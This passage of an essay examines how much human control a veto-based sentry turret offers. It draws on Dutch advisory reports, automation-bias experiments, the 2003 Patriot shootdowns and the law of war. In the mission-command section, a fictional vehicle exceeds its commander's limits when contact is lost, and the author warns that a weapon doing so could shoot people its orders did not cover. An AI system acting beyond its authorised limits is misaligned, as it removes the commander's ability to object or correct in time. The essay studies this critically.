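The advance-judgment view goes further, because it doesn't require a person at the end of the countdown. A well-known version appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on foreign affairs (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV). The report distinguishes two meanings of "the loop". The narrow loop is the weapon's own selection and engagement of a target. The wider loop includes the earlier steps in which people set an objective, choose a weapon, plan its use and consider the likely harm to civilians. If nobody can stop a weapon after activation, humans are outside the narrow loop but still inside the wider one.

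In the wider loop, people limit the type of target, the area and the length of time. The advisers conclude that the weapon "does not make any decisions" and only applies human rules to what its sensors detect. The definitive decision to use force comes earlier, when a commander activates the weapon. That commander must therefore know how likely the weapon is to misread a signal, and whether its settings could allow attacks on false targets.

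Such weapons date back at least to the Second World War. The advisers mention a German torpedo from that war that traveled 400 meters, then switched on its microphones and turned toward the sound of a ship's propeller. Any judgment the crew made about the target came before launch.

At the fence, a commander might limit the turret's targets to people on foot in a cleared strip 50 meters deep, between midnight and 4 a.m., who have ignored two warnings. On the advance-judgment view, an operator's silence then doesn't delegate the decision to the machine, because the commander has already decided that anyone who meets this description is a target. If critics argued that a veto design reverses the presumption of civilian status, the commander would reply that the planning had already settled any doubt about that status.

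But the commander settled it for a category of people, without knowing who would turn up. If the commander is right to be 99 percent sure that no civilian will enter the strip on any one night, and the nights are independent, the chance that at least one civilian enters over 90 nights is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent. The time limit therefore matters a great deal. It works well for a torpedo because the search is short, but badly for a fence that somebody has to guard every night.

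The same reasoning may also justify some minefields. A marked minefield that disarms itself after a month has a limited area, a limited duration and a target type that people chose in advance, but most governments have banned mines that a person sets off. Someone who defends the turret because its commander set the limits would have to explain why such limits don't also justify the minefield. The turret's warnings are one possible answer, since a mine gives the person no chance to turn back.

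Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the wider loop only for targets that commanders already know about and can map. A weapon that searches for targets of opportunity may encounter conditions that its planners never considered, and a state that cannot influence the weapon after launch cannot reliably fulfill its duty of care to civilians. They cite the ICRC, which in 2019 also rejected the view that control in the wider loop is enough to meet the law's requirements.

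They also cite Brimstone, a British anti-armor missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" marked out by a human. The Dutch advisers list it among the weapons with a human out of the loop. An earlier version could work only in this way. The British judged it incompatible with their rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a laser-guided mode that let a human pick the target. The British had good reason to want the missile, but they found the kill box's limits insufficient in a war fought among civilians. This does not show that a kill box is always unlawful.

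The idea also met resistance in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, where the GroenLinks (Green Left) party objected that the government was settling for control in the wider loop when it should insist at least on control on the loop. The cabinet replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if armies use them responsibly, and that it rejected only "fully autonomous" weapons, which are not under human control.

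By 2021 the advisers had become stricter. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) calls for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the advisers now consider a learning system that nobody can stop to lack meaningful human control. They still want human control at every stage from design to use, and they want the Netherlands to invest in semi-autonomous weapons under regulation. Their new position is a stronger objection to an automatic turret than to one with a working veto, but they no longer consider advance limits sufficient on their own.

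### Advance control directives

If commanders are to judge in advance, they need a way to do it properly and prove that they did. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests borrowing a method from medicine. Devitt starts from much the same problem as Sharkey, which is that people cannot speed up deliberate reasoning to match the pace of a machine. Sharkey concludes that the weapon must wait for the human, whereas Devitt asks whether the human could finish deliberating before the weapon starts.

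An advance control directive would record what a commander authorizes an autonomous system to do while nobody can intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want or refuse if they later became unable to decide. The commander would prepare the control directive with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and experts in simulation. Together they would run the system through many scenarios, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. They would then set the conditions for each action, and the commander would sign the directive.

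The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions it may carry out and their limits, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for what and require records for later review. In Devitt's view, a commander who received only part of the relevant information, or who signed under pressure, would not be fully morally responsible. In medicine, a directive that follows a single conversation carries less weight than one that follows sustained discussion with experts, and Devitt would judge military directives the same way.

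For the turret, the directive would have to specify what happens if the person limps, appears to be a child, stops and then moves again, or shouts back in another language. Writing these rules would be a useful test even for an army that kept a human in charge of every shot. If the commander and the lawyers cannot agree on what the gun should do in one of these cases, the gun should not fire by default in that case.

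Devitt acknowledges the model's weakness. Extensive evidence shows that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a narrow set of functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. The second point does little to address the danger at the fence, which is that the person outside changes their mind, drops a weapon or turns to leave, and the machine carries on.

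Another gap in the analogy is that a patient signs for a risk to their own body, while a commander signs for an attack that may kill a stranger who has not consented. Devitt responds to a related objection, that commanders risk less than patients do, by pointing out that they risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Those risks give the commander a reason to be careful, but the stranger still has not consented.

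Devitt claims only that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification. Devitt does not recommend any particular weapon, and the less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners. An army could therefore adopt the directive and still require an operator to approve each shot.

### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase in a different sense. They want to replace meaningful human control with a standard based on mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates, which could be machines, work out how to achieve that purpose. They argue that direct control depends on continuous communication links that an enemy will attack, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes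 autonomy worth having.

Their worked example is a fictional medical evacuation, with no shooting. A commander sends a wounded soldier to a field hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle and chooses one of three routes it offers. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle by 2 to 3 percent, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's wider aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision when contact returns.

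The vehicle thus exceeded its limit when nobody could enforce it. That was sensible for an ambulance, because waiting might have killed the patient. A gun operating on the same logic might shoot someone its orders did not cover and report it afterwards, when it would be too late for the commander to object.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that AI systems may behave unpredictably. They rely on training, testing and limits on the machine's choices to keep it within the commander's intent. If armies apply the idea to lethal force, those limits would have to prevent a weapon that loses contact from doing more than its orders allow, though it might be free to do less, such as hold fire or withdraw.

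### Speed and saturation attacks

In a saturation attack, an enemy sends more missiles, rockets or drones at once than the defenders can deal with one by one. If ten rockets arrive within ten seconds, a single operator has one second for each, which is too short for a considered approval or veto. This is the best reason for letting a countdown run out, and most critics of autonomous weapons already allow for it.

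In such an attack, the veto gives the supervisor little real control. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defenses need a response "incompatible with human reaction times". They suggest special rules for these defenses and a display that colors each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile. The Dutch advisers similarly conceded in 2015 that a supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement but can still shut the system down afterwards.

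During those ten seconds, the protection of an airliner or a friendly jet depends on what people decided beforehand about target types, areas and times. The limited-veto view therefore relies on advance judgment even in the case where it is most persuasive, and its supporters should probably admit this instead of counting the operator as a safeguard.

None of this applies to a person on foot. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, who has written that for many uses a human could authorize each target "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay".

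### Lost communications

ARI regards lost communications as the strongest operational case for autonomy. Enemies will jam, fake or destroy the links between weapons and their operators. When they succeed, a weapon that needs permission becomes useless, but one that can act alone can continue the mission.

But the same failure removes the chance to correct a mistake, because an operator who cannot send an approval cannot send a veto either, and cannot learn that the target has surrendered or that a family has walked into the area. ARI raises this objection itself. It notes that the risk of an unintended attack is highest when people cannot recall the weapon, and concludes that the arguments for and against autonomy here are "built from the same set of facts".

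The default when the operator is silent also determines what an enemy gains by jamming the link. If the turret holds fire when the link fails, the enemy can disable it and put the soldiers at the post at risk. If it fires, the enemy can remove the human from every shot, which puts anyone outside the fence at risk. The enemy might then drive unarmed people toward the fence, either to use up the turret's ammunition or to cause a massacre that its owners would have to explain.

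An army can reduce the risk of losing contact with a fixed gun by burying a cable, adding a second link and stationing a soldier nearby who can take over. The argument for letting the countdown run out is stronger for a weapon deep in enemy territory, where no cable can reach. But such a weapon is also likely to meet situations that its planners did not foresee, and nobody on its own side will be close enough to notice.

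### Danger to sentries and human error

Autonomy can protect sentries who might be shot while guarding a fence. Most of this benefit comes from moving them to a remote post, which is also possible when the weapon needs an operator's approval to fire. The remaining reason to let a countdown run out is the danger that an attacker gets through while the operator hesitates.

How serious this is depends on the attacker's speed. The turret at the fence detects a person 400 meters away and spends 45 seconds on its warnings and decision window. Someone running at 5 meters a second covers 225 meters in that time and still has 175 meters to go. If the turret holds fire, a second operator has another 35 seconds to respond.

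A car is much harder to deal with. At 60 kilometers an hour, it covers the 400 meters in 24 seconds and reaches the fence during the second warning. If it carries a bomb, soldiers may die because the gun waited for approval. ARI's rule, read literally, would let the gun fire after five seconds of silence. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require at least human approval, because there is a person in the car. Their approach protects a driver who misunderstood the signal, at some risk to the soldiers. An army could reduce that risk with barriers or by detecting cars farther out, but could not eliminate it.

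The last operational reason is that people make mistakes under stress. Soldiers get tired and overloaded, and Devitt argues that commanders can think better in planning and simulation than in the middle of a fight. Sharkey's evidence about hurried reasoning also supports this. If operators judge so badly under pressure, an army may have reason not to trust them with the final decision.

One reply is that machines, though calm, also make mistakes about what they see. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to tests in which learning systems made bizarre errors that a human would easily have noticed. They add that even Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favors autonomous weapons in principle, has listed "daunting problems" that engineers must solve before such weapons can comply with the law.

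Much of the operator's stress comes from the countdown itself, because they know that the gun will fire if they freeze. An army that wants a second check unaffected by stress could use a turret that fires only if a person approves and the software detects no raised hands. A frightened operator then could not shoot someone the software had identified as surrendering.

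## Can a person stop a wrong shot in the time allowed?

A veto helps the person at the fence only if the operator can use it before the decision window ends. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, understand the scene, doubt the machine's proposal, decide to stop the gun and press the button. A delay at one step leaves less time for the next, and if the operator fails at any step, the gun can still fire.

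Suppose the turret proposes to shoot a shepherd, and the operator has a 90 percent chance of completing each of the five steps in time. If those chances are independent, the operator saves the shepherd about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice they are not independent, because a tired operator will probably do badly at all five. Still, a system can work well at every step and fail often overall. In an approval design, a missed alert means no shot, so the most important mistake is failing to doubt that the target is correct.

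### Four drones and a 30-second veto

An experiment in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) closely resembles the turret's countdown. Twelve people supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. Nine were Air Force officers or officer trainees, and nine had flown aircraft. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person ran two half-hour missions, a calm one with seven changes of plan and a busy one with 13.

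The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation.

| Level on the Sheridan–Verplank scale | What the software did | Who fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the schedule in a table | The operator |
| 2 | Drew the schedule as a colored timeline | The operator |
| 4 | Drew the timeline, flagged busy periods and suggested delays | The operator |
| 6 | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired the weapons | The software, unless the operator vetoed |

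At level 6, a box with a countdown timer appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the operator could use it to cancel the action.

The veto group had the best average score, although in the busy mission its lead was significant only over the level 4 group. Its drones also spent the least time waiting for their operator. Observers rated the group best at understanding the current situation, but no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. The rating for understanding depended partly on how long drones sat at targets because an operator had lost track of them. This favored the veto group, because software that fires by itself seldom leaves a drone sitting at a target.

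During each mission, a red message and a sound alerted the operator when a target was no longer on the list, and destroying it after that counted as a serious error. The report's summary says that the veto group made more of these errors, which it describes as destroying friendly targets, but the detailed results give little support for this. The 12 participants made eight such errors in total, and the differences between the levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.88, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The level 1 group, whose members fired every weapon themselves, made the most, but each group had only three people, so one more mistake could have changed the order.

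The experiment therefore doesn't show that a veto leads to more friendly-fire kills than firing by hand, and it is far too small to show that a veto is safe. It does show that operators erred more often when they were busier. They made seven errors in roughly 36 chances in the busy mission (about three chances each) and one error in roughly 24 chances in the calm mission (about two each).

The veto group correctly canceled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five. The other eight times, operators deleted the target from the drone's flight plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues took this to mean that the operators understood the problem well, but also suspected that they saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, and so hesitated to interfere with firing. The operator of a sentry gun has no flight plan to edit and would have to rely on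 the button.

Noticing was the weakest of the five steps. Drones usually sat idle or went wrong because the operator didn't realize they needed attention. These lapses accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the calm mission and 72 percent in the busy one. One operator took nearly five minutes to see that a drone had stopped following its plan. Another, who was overloaded, gave up on a drone and left it circling for more than seven minutes. The simulated drones could wait that long, but a countdown would have ended long before then.

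### Approval and veto side by side

Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, the approval design, because they thought it too similar to the levels next to it. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009), a master's thesis, compared approval directly with a veto. The 24 participants were students at an aeronautical university: a third were pilots, a third were training in air traffic control and a third were studying human factors. Each flew one simulated drone mission with approval and one with a veto, in random order.

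On each mission, the drone sent back 15 pictures of ground vehicles. Software drew a red box around any vehicle it classified as a threat, and was correct 80 percent of the time. In the approval mission, the software did nothing with a picture until the participant accepted or rejected it. In the veto mission, the software processed the picture automatically after 15 seconds, the same time limit as at the fence, unless the participant intervened. The participant could restart the countdown by pressing a hold button.

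| Average result | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Workload score | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment was small, but the variances in the thesis imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of about two percentage points either side of zero, so a large difference in accuracy is unlikely under these conditions.

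The conditions were easy, however. Participants answered in less than four seconds on average, so the 15-second limit seldom ran out, and what the system did by default when no one answered hardly mattered. Most pictures were clear at a glance. A few remained unclear no matter how long anyone looked, so participants guessed and moved on.

The study does provide some evidence that a human veto can work. The software was wrong about 20 percent of the time and the participants less than 5 percent, so they must have caught at least three quarters of its mistakes. People can correct a machine quickly if the mistake is visible in the picture and checking is their main task.

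Participants were slower to respond when an alert appeared elsewhere on the screen. They also had to watch for intruding aircraft and a warning light, and respond to each by typing a code. These responses took 7 to 8 seconds on average, about half the time allowed at the fence. Response times varied widely between people, especially for the intruding aircraft.

Earlier studies that Reynolds cites were less favorable to the veto. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that approval led to more efficient missions and better awareness, and in 2004 that a veto led to a higher workload and poorer performance. In 2005, Wasson used the same missions as Reynolds and found nearly equal accuracy (89 percent with approval and 88 percent with a veto), but operators took 6.0 seconds to answer with a veto and 4.6 with approval. These comparisons suggest that, for an attentive operator, a veto is at best as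 good as approval.

Airline pilots in a 1998 study generally preferred approval to a veto, but shifted toward the veto when they were busy, short of time or facing a complex task. They would also be least likely to catch a mistake under those conditions.

### Does awareness take three to seven seconds?

ARI, which wants a minimum window of 5 seconds, says that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit beyond about 7. It cites a laboratory study of people watching traffic scenes, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), and a 2011 Canadian report on telling friend from foe in combat.

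Other driving research supports the upper figure as an average, but some drivers take much longer. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) report that drivers who have been looking away need about 7 seconds to regain awareness. Claims Journal (2017) describes a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when nothing was urgent. Drivers who had been busy with another task took longer. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to allow for this whole range instead of the average. This matters even more for a gun, because a window equal to the median response time is too short for half of responses.

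Some of this should apply to a turret operator too. Anyone who has been looking at something else needs several seconds to take in a new scene, and some people need much longer. The 7 seconds cover only the second of the five steps, so the operator still has to doubt, decide and act after that.

The operator's task is also harder in ways that a driving study cannot measure. Drivers see a familiar scene, in color and from close up, and mainly need to know where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. An operator must work out from a thermal image what a stranger intends and whether the law protects that person. More time may not help if the image doesn't contain the answer, as with the few unclear pictures in Reynolds's experiment.

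The alerts also differ in meaning. An automated car alerts the driver to take over because the automation has reached its limits, which gives the driver a reason to look carefully. The operator gets no such reason from a turret's proposal, because the machine appears to be working normally.

Three to seven seconds is therefore best read as a lower bound on the time an operator needs to see what is there. ARI says that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with its proposed minimum of five seconds.

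An army could measure how much time operators of its own turret need by adapting a method from driving research. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, researchers compared drivers who took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard with drivers who had been in control all along. The army could similarly find the shortest window in which newly alerted operators stop as many wrong shots as operators who have watched the person since the first warning.

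### Why operators fail to doubt

Even an operator with enough time may not use it to question the machine. In a 1992 experiment on automation bias, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of that group did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

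*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), which recounts that experiment, distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the machine without checking easily available evidence against it. In the strong form, they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A longer decision window might help with the weak form by giving the operator time to check, but it would do little about the strong form.

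Experience does not reliably prevent people from relying too much on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from an automated system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In a 1998 study of pilots, experienced pilots were more likely than others to overlook a problem that the automation had not flagged.

The bias can affect nearly everyone in an experiment. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a study by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect directions from an automated aid, even though they had contrary evidence and could have verified it.

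These results look very different from Reynolds's, where participants caught most of the software's mistakes. The most likely explanation is that Reynolds had told them to check software that was wrong in one case out of five. Such frequent mistakes keep people alert. An operator whose turret has been right about 500 proposals in a row has much less reason to examine the next one closely, so making the software more accurate may make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

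Time pressure seems to increase reliance on the machine, though the evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2009) had people match missiles to missions and tightened the timing toward the end. Participants then used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. People can use a tool more often without accepting its mistakes, so this supports only part of Sharkey's claim that hurried people stop deliberating.

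Jovchevski and colleagues add that some errors under time pressure aren't automation bias, because an operator who had no chance to check the machine's output didn't neglect to check it. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system that listed possible targets in Gaza, sometimes spent only a few seconds on each. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, they argue, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system. By the same reasoning, much of the blame for a missed veto shifts from the operator to whoever set the length of the countdown.

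Distance may weaken doubt further. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting people feel less responsible for the harm they do through it. The argument draws partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 percent when the person was out of sight. Milgram's participants had to act to cause harm, while someone supervising a veto design only has to let the clock run, which is probably easier.

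Accountability seems to help. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors, both in following bad advice and in missing what the automation had not flagged. An approval design could use this by making the operator record a reason for each shot. This would be harder in a veto design, because an operator who lets a shot go ahead has taken no action to justify. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add "friction" by prompting users to reflect before they accept a machine's output, but a 15-second countdown leaves little time for reflection.

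### Ten seconds to veto a Patriot

The Patriot crews that shot down the British Tornado and then the American F/A-18 in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Cummings, who cites a report from that year by the Army's own air defense command. The crews' displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews admitted they lacked training for such a complex system.

The operator may have had even less time in the Tornado case. ARI, drawing on a 2017 study by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, says that the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile hitting it. If that period includes the missile's flight, the operator had less time than that to prevent the launch.

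The Army responded by ordering its launchers to standby, which should have worked like an approval design, with nothing able to fire until a person took a deliberate step. Later, a tactical director ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, apparently meaning only to prepare. The system was set to engage automatically, so the order set off the engagement, and the battery shot down the F/A-18. Hawley concluded, in the study ARI quotes, that the director "either did not know that, or he did not remember" it in the heat of the moment.

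A longer countdown would not necessarily have helped, because the director didn't know there was a shot to stop. The step meant to give a human control had instead set off the shot. At the fence, the equivalent would be a turret that fires on an old proposal as soon as somebody switches it back on. Its designers should make preparing the gun and approving a shot separate actions, and should ensure that a proposal lapses when the gun goes to standby.

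*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarizes a 2005 review of Patriot's performance in Iraq by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board found a chain of human and mechanical failures, and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. The guidance correctly pointed out that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile, but a setting chosen for missiles also affected aircraft, which are much more likely to be friendly.

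Training made the problem worse by emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. Crews had also learned to trust Patriot after it did well in the 1991 Gulf War.

Kahn and colleagues also report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with Cummings's account of a ten-second veto. Sharkey cites the shootdowns as failures of the veto, but if a crew member did confirm a shot, approval also failed in at least one of them, and replacing the veto with an approval button would not have prevented that shootdown.

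### How the Navy uses a similar system

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, offers almost the same choices as Patriot.

| What the crew leaves to the software | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; people identify each aircraft | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifying aircraft | Three "doctrines" that the crew can switch on separately | Automatic identification |
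| Choosing threats, which people then engage | Auto SM | Semiautomatic engagement |
| Firing, unless a person halts it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

The difference is in how the two services run these systems. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when the software is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material warns them that the equipment may fail. A 1991 manual says that if an aircraft does not answer the electronic query used to tell friend from foe, the query system may be at fault, and the crew should send as many of its own aircraft as possible to look.

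But according to the same passage, if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This is a default for when no answer comes, written for people instead of software, and it favors firing. Keeping humans in charge doesn't ensure restraint if their instructions are to treat an unanswered question as a threat.

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased toward the system and the Navy as biased toward the human. They do not conclude that the Navy's approach is safe, since the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct information from Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. There have been too few such disasters to say which service has the lower error rate. The comparison does show that how much operators question a weapon depends on their staffing and training as well as on the weapon's automatic modes. A commander can change staffing and training without changing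 the software.

### A drone crew with ten minutes

Much more time can make a difference, as a case from August 2007 shows. *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) describes how the crew of an armed Reaper drone, working from a base near Las Vegas, saw four people on a hilltop in eastern Afghanistan at 2 a.m. local time. An American raiding party was due to pass in a few hours. Nobody had reported friendly soldiers on the hill, and the crew agreed that the four were insurgents. Colonel David Sullivan ordered the countdown, and the pilot began a ten-minute missile launch sequence.

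Then Sullivan noticed that two of the figures were doing sit-ups and push-ups. After years of watching small groups of Taliban fighters, the colonel did not believe they would exercise. Commanders on the ground asked their units to check once more, and Sullivan saw one of the figures on the screen pick up a phone. With minutes to spare, Sullivan stopped the strike on the four figures, who were American troops.

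By the time the countdown began, the crew had discussed the target, wrongly agreed on it and approved the strike, so an approval rule alone would not have stopped the missile. The soldiers were saved because the sequence left time for new evidence to appear and for someone else to check it. In 15 seconds, the crew might have seen only four shapes. The physicist Jürgen Altmann told Anderson that controlling a drone by satellite adds a delay of at least half a second. That delay hardly matters in ten minutes, but it takes up at least a tenth of a five-second window.

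This is a single story, told by an officer who comes out of it well. Nobody can count the strikes in which the decisive detail never appeared, or appeared and went unnoticed. Still, the story suggests that an operator needs a way to pause the clock while somebody checks. Reynolds's simulator had a hold button for this, and a turret could have one too. An operator facing an attacker on foot would often have time to use it, since the attacker in the earlier example still had 35 seconds to run after the window ended.

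### Measuring the operator's contribution

An operator may be present, awake and able to act in time, and still have almost no effect on whom the system shoots. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that effect using entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A choice that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

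Let Y be the machine's classification (target or not) and X the human's choice (fire or hold). For a weapon in which the human's choice settles the outcome, the human's share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the human will choose, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The score is 0 if the machine's classification perfectly predicts the human's choice and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all.

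Suppose the turret's software classifies 20 of 100 people as targets. The operator refuses to fire on four of the 20 and does not fire on the other 80.

1. The operator fires in 16 cases out of 100, so H(X) = −0.16 log₂ 0.16 − 0.84 log₂ 0.84, or about 0.634 bits.
2. In the 80 cases that the software did not classify as targets, the operator always holds, so no uncertainty remains.
3. In the other 20 cases, the operator refuses one time in five, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. These cases are a fifth of the total, so H(X|Y) = 0.2 × 0.722, or about 0.144 bits.
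4. The operator's share is 0.144 / 0.634, or about 23 percent.

An operator who agreed with the software every time would score zero. If the operator wanted to refuse four shots but vetoed only two before time ran out, the share would fall to about 14 percent.

Douer and Meyer then calculated how the share depends on the sensitivity of the human and of the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from non-targets. The results come from a model, not from measurements of real operators. Douer and Meyer assumed that one in five of the people or objects detected is a target, and that the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is.

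The human's share drops below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's. It is close to zero when the machine's sensitivity is more than triple, because a sensible operator defers to the machine. When the two are equally sensitive, the human's share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop is a poor indicator of how much the human contributes.

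The operator's influence depends on values as well as on the ability to identify targets. The operator and the machine's designers may disagree about how bad it is to shoot a civilian, and so set very different thresholds for firing. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the human, a more than tenfold difference in thresholds raised the human's share from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. An operator who is much more reluctant to kill than the designers were can therefore keep a real influence over a more sensitive machine.

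An important weakness of the measure is that it counts good and bad influence alike. An operator who picked the four refusals at random would also score 23 percent. An attentive operator who agreed with the software every time because it happened to be right would score zero, despite being ready to stop a wrong shot. The model also leaves out time, and it treats approval and veto designs the same way because it assumes that the operator always makes a choice.

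Douer and Meyer also assume that the human and the machine base their judgments on separate information, such as what a target looks like and what signals it gives off. That assumption fails at the fence, where the turret's operator sees the same thermal picture that the software has just classified. Anything that misled the software may mislead the operator too, so the operator probably contributes less than the model predicts. A second camera at another angle, or a guard on the radio who can see the fence, might do more to prevent a wrong shot than a few extra seconds with the same picture.

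## Does failure to obey a warning show hostile intent?

The turret at the fence moves to its next step because the person outside has not obeyed its warning. The operator may also take this failure to obey as the best available sign that the person means harm. The reliability of that sign depends on why people fail to obey warnings, and there are at least six reasons.

| Reason | What might be happening at the fence | Does it suggest hostile intent? |
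|---|---|---|
| Did not hear | The person is deaf, wears a hood or is walking into the wind | No |
| Did not understand | The person speaks another language, or thinks the voice is addressing someone else | No |
| Could not obey in time | The person is driving a loaded truck downhill | No |
| Panicked | The person runs or freezes when the voice comes out of the dark | No |
| Is wounded or ill | The person is stumbling toward the only lights in sight | No, and the law may forbid an attack |
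| Refuses | The person wants to attack, smuggle cigarettes or reach a relative | Sometimes |

The turret detects only that the shape is still moving after 20 seconds, which is consistent with all six possibilities. The person may not even hear the warning. A loudspeaker that produces 120 decibels at one meter delivers about 68 at 400 meters in still air, only slightly louder than ordinary conversation.

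Refusal is the only reason for disobeying a warning that bears on intent, and even refusal proves little. American rules of engagement define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force. A smuggler who hears and understands the warning but keeps walking has refused an order without threatening anyone.

Disobedience is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attackers disobey more often than other people. Suppose 90 percent of attackers would ignore the first warning, and 30 percent of harmless people would fail to obey it. Disobedience then triples the odds that the person is an attacker, but an attack is still unlikely if attackers are rare. The 90 percent figure may also be too high, since a clever attacker could stop, raise both hands and wait for a guard to come closer.

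Failure to obey five warnings through one loudspeaker in one language may be hardly stronger evidence of hostile intent than failure to obey one, because the warnings don't fail independently. A person who is deaf to the first warning is deaf to the fifth. If the failures were independent and each warning had a 30 percent chance of failing with a harmless person, all five would fail only about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵). A searchlight, a flare or a second language would add more evidence than another repetition.

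### What the law of war says about warnings

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt, also requires them under Article 57 to give "effective advance warning" of an attack that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning is meant to let civilians get out of the way. Those who stay keep their protection as civilians, whether they ignored the warning or never received it, and the attacker must still take care to spare them.

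The Protocol does not specify how many seconds people must have to respond to a warning. An effective warning presumably has to reach people, be understandable to them, and leave them time to act on it. These requirements cover the first three rows of the table.

Enemy soldiers are different because an army may normally attack them without first establishing that they have hostile intent. The philosopher Robert Sparrow notes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that soldiers also don't usually have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking. Disobeying a warning therefore adds nothing to the right of a turret's owners to fire on someone they already know is an enemy soldier. It also doesn't establish whether an unidentified person is one.

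A soldier's protection from attack depends on whether they have stopped fighting. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. This covers people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British organization Article 36, Brehm (2019) adds that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not a protected person, and that nobody may conduct hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

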